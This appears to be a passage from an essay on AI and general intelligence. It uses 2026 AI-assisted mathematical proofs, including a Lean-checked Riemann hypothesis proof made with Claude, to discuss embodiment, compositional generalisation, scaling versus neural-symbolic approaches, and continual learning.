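Some researchers trace even abstract mathematics to bodily experience, so AI's recent proofs are a useful test of that view. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The original hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step. The next day, the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the original hypothesis and expressed "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

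OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. In September, it announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. The company said one of its internal models had produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when AGI Society described it that month.

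These results are strong evidence that a system can do advanced abstract work without a body of its own. They don't show that mathematics could have arisen without bodies, because the models learned from text written by people who had them. People also guided some of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. OpenAI's results from single prompts suggest that models can sometimes succeed without being given those strategies.

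The proofs leave many other abilities untested. A mathematical problem has an exact statement and fixed rules, and Lean can check whether a proof is right. A model that could solve a famous problem about fluids might still be unable to carry a bowl of soup without spilling it, or to predict at a glance which way the soup will slop. The proofs also don't test whether a model can learn a job over several months, notice that a colleague is upset, or decide what is worth doing when nobody can check the answer.

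### How much systematicity is enough?

The argument that general intelligence requires compositional generalisation is stronger than the argument that it requires a body, because it doesn't depend on how people happen to develop. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words. Even if only one in 10³⁰ made sense, there would be 10³⁰ sensible strings, far too many for a machine to store a separate response to each. A system that can respond well to most of them has to reuse what it knows about their parts. This argument doesn't establish that the system must contain explicit symbols, because it is only about behaviour.

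General intelligence also doesn't require recombining familiar parts perfectly. The participants in Lake and Baroni's experiment got about a fifth of the new instructions wrong, and we don't usually doubt that people have general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. By that standard, a machine could make some mistakes of this kind and still do better than most people.

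*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires a system to match people across the full range of cognitive abilities, so excelling at one ability would not make up for doing much worse than people at another. A model that proved great theorems but often confused who did what to whom would not meet the definition.

The kind of error also matters. Suppose two systems each misunderstand 5% of sentences. One makes random slips and usually gets the sentence right on a second reading, while the other always misunderstands sentences containing "unless". The second system has the sort of arbitrary gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted, and rereading won't help. A reasonable standard would therefore allow occasional slips that a system can notice and correct, but few permanent gaps in ordinary language.

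Correction matters as much for proofs as for other long chains of steps. If each line of the Riemann proof had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance of getting all 17 million right would have been about one in 24 million. Claude is very unlikely to have written that reliably on its first attempt, but it didn't have to, because Lean could reject bad steps.

People disagree about whether the model deserves credit for this reliability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to make up for a weakness, such as searching the web because it can't reliably recall facts. They might also say that a model that depends on a checker lacks part of the ability. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent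 when given a calculator, and recommend giving human participants the same tools.

### What counts as scale?

The dispute over scaling also depends on which parts of a system account for its success. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision to argue that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems. General methods that used more computation, he argued, had eventually outperformed those systems. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that can keep improving with more computation.

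Marcus argues instead for neural-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He thinks networks alone generalise unreliably to cases unlike their training data. In a survey of researchers for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the results of 2026, and respondents may have had different ideas of what "current approaches" included.

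Sutton's lesson is broader than the claim that scale alone is enough, because it also allows new training signals. Reinforcement learning, for example, is the sort of general method that Sutton recommends. The table shows how some of the main sources of progress measure up to each standard.

| Source of progress | Scale alone? | Fits Sutton's lesson? | Neural-symbolic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models and more text | Yes | Partly, because the text contains human knowledge | No |
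| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | No, it adds a training signal | Yes | Partly, if a symbolic program checks the answers |
| Longer reasoning | Only if the method and training stay the same | Yes, if it works as a search | Disputed |
| Running code or a proof checker | No, it adds a component | Partly, because people built the tool | Yes |
| A harness with a strategy designed by people | No | No, as far as the strategy is concerned | Often |
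| Adding images or robot recordings to text | No, it adds a kind of input | Yes, if a general method learns from them | No |

Both sides can therefore claim the same successes. Supporters of Sutton can say that a general-purpose model, trained with enormous computation, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Supporters of Marcus can reply that Lean is a symbolic program and that the proof consists of 17 million lines of formal code. Marcus argued similarly in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had accidentally vindicated neural-symbolic AI because it could run code. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser also interviewed, thinks language is the ability that makes others possible. On that view, a model's use of other programs shows how much it gained from learning language.

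These claims conflict less than they seem to. Sutton mainly objects to researchers building their own knowledge of a problem into systems, while Marcus thinks networks need symbols. Both could be right if a network learns from rewards when to write a program and how to use the result. They would disagree more clearly about a system with handwritten rules, or a network that reasoned reliably without explicit symbols.

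The strongest models have changed in several ways at once, so their success doesn't show that scale alone would have been enough. Researchers could measure how much each change contributes by removing a model's tools, shortening its reasoning, and training smaller versions in the same way. The contributions would probably differ between tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, preserving Astra's earlier reasoning raised its score more than letting it reason for longer.

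### Agents and static data

Paolo and colleagues' criticism of static training applies to an LLM learning to predict existing text, but not to reinforcement learning in a digital environment. There, an agent's own actions determine much of what it learns from, which makes it more like the active kitten than the passive one. As a coding agent improves, for example, it tries approaches that its earlier version would never have reached.

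A model can still be static after training if its parameters no longer change. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given, and they think AI systems should be able to keep learning and retain what they learn. A person usually needs less help in the second month of a new job than in the first, but a model with fixed parameters has to rely on notes or a long record of earlier work. Giving a model a body would not solve this problem, because a robot's parameters can be fixed too.

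Sutton has also questioned whether LLMs are a good example of his lesson, since they use enormous computation but also depend heavily on what people have written. He thought systems that learn directly from experience might overtake them, much as general methods had overtaken hand-built chess programs. In 2025, he and the computer scientist David Silver argued that agents should learn mainly from their own experience. Agents that learn first from text and then from the results of their own actions fall between these two approaches.
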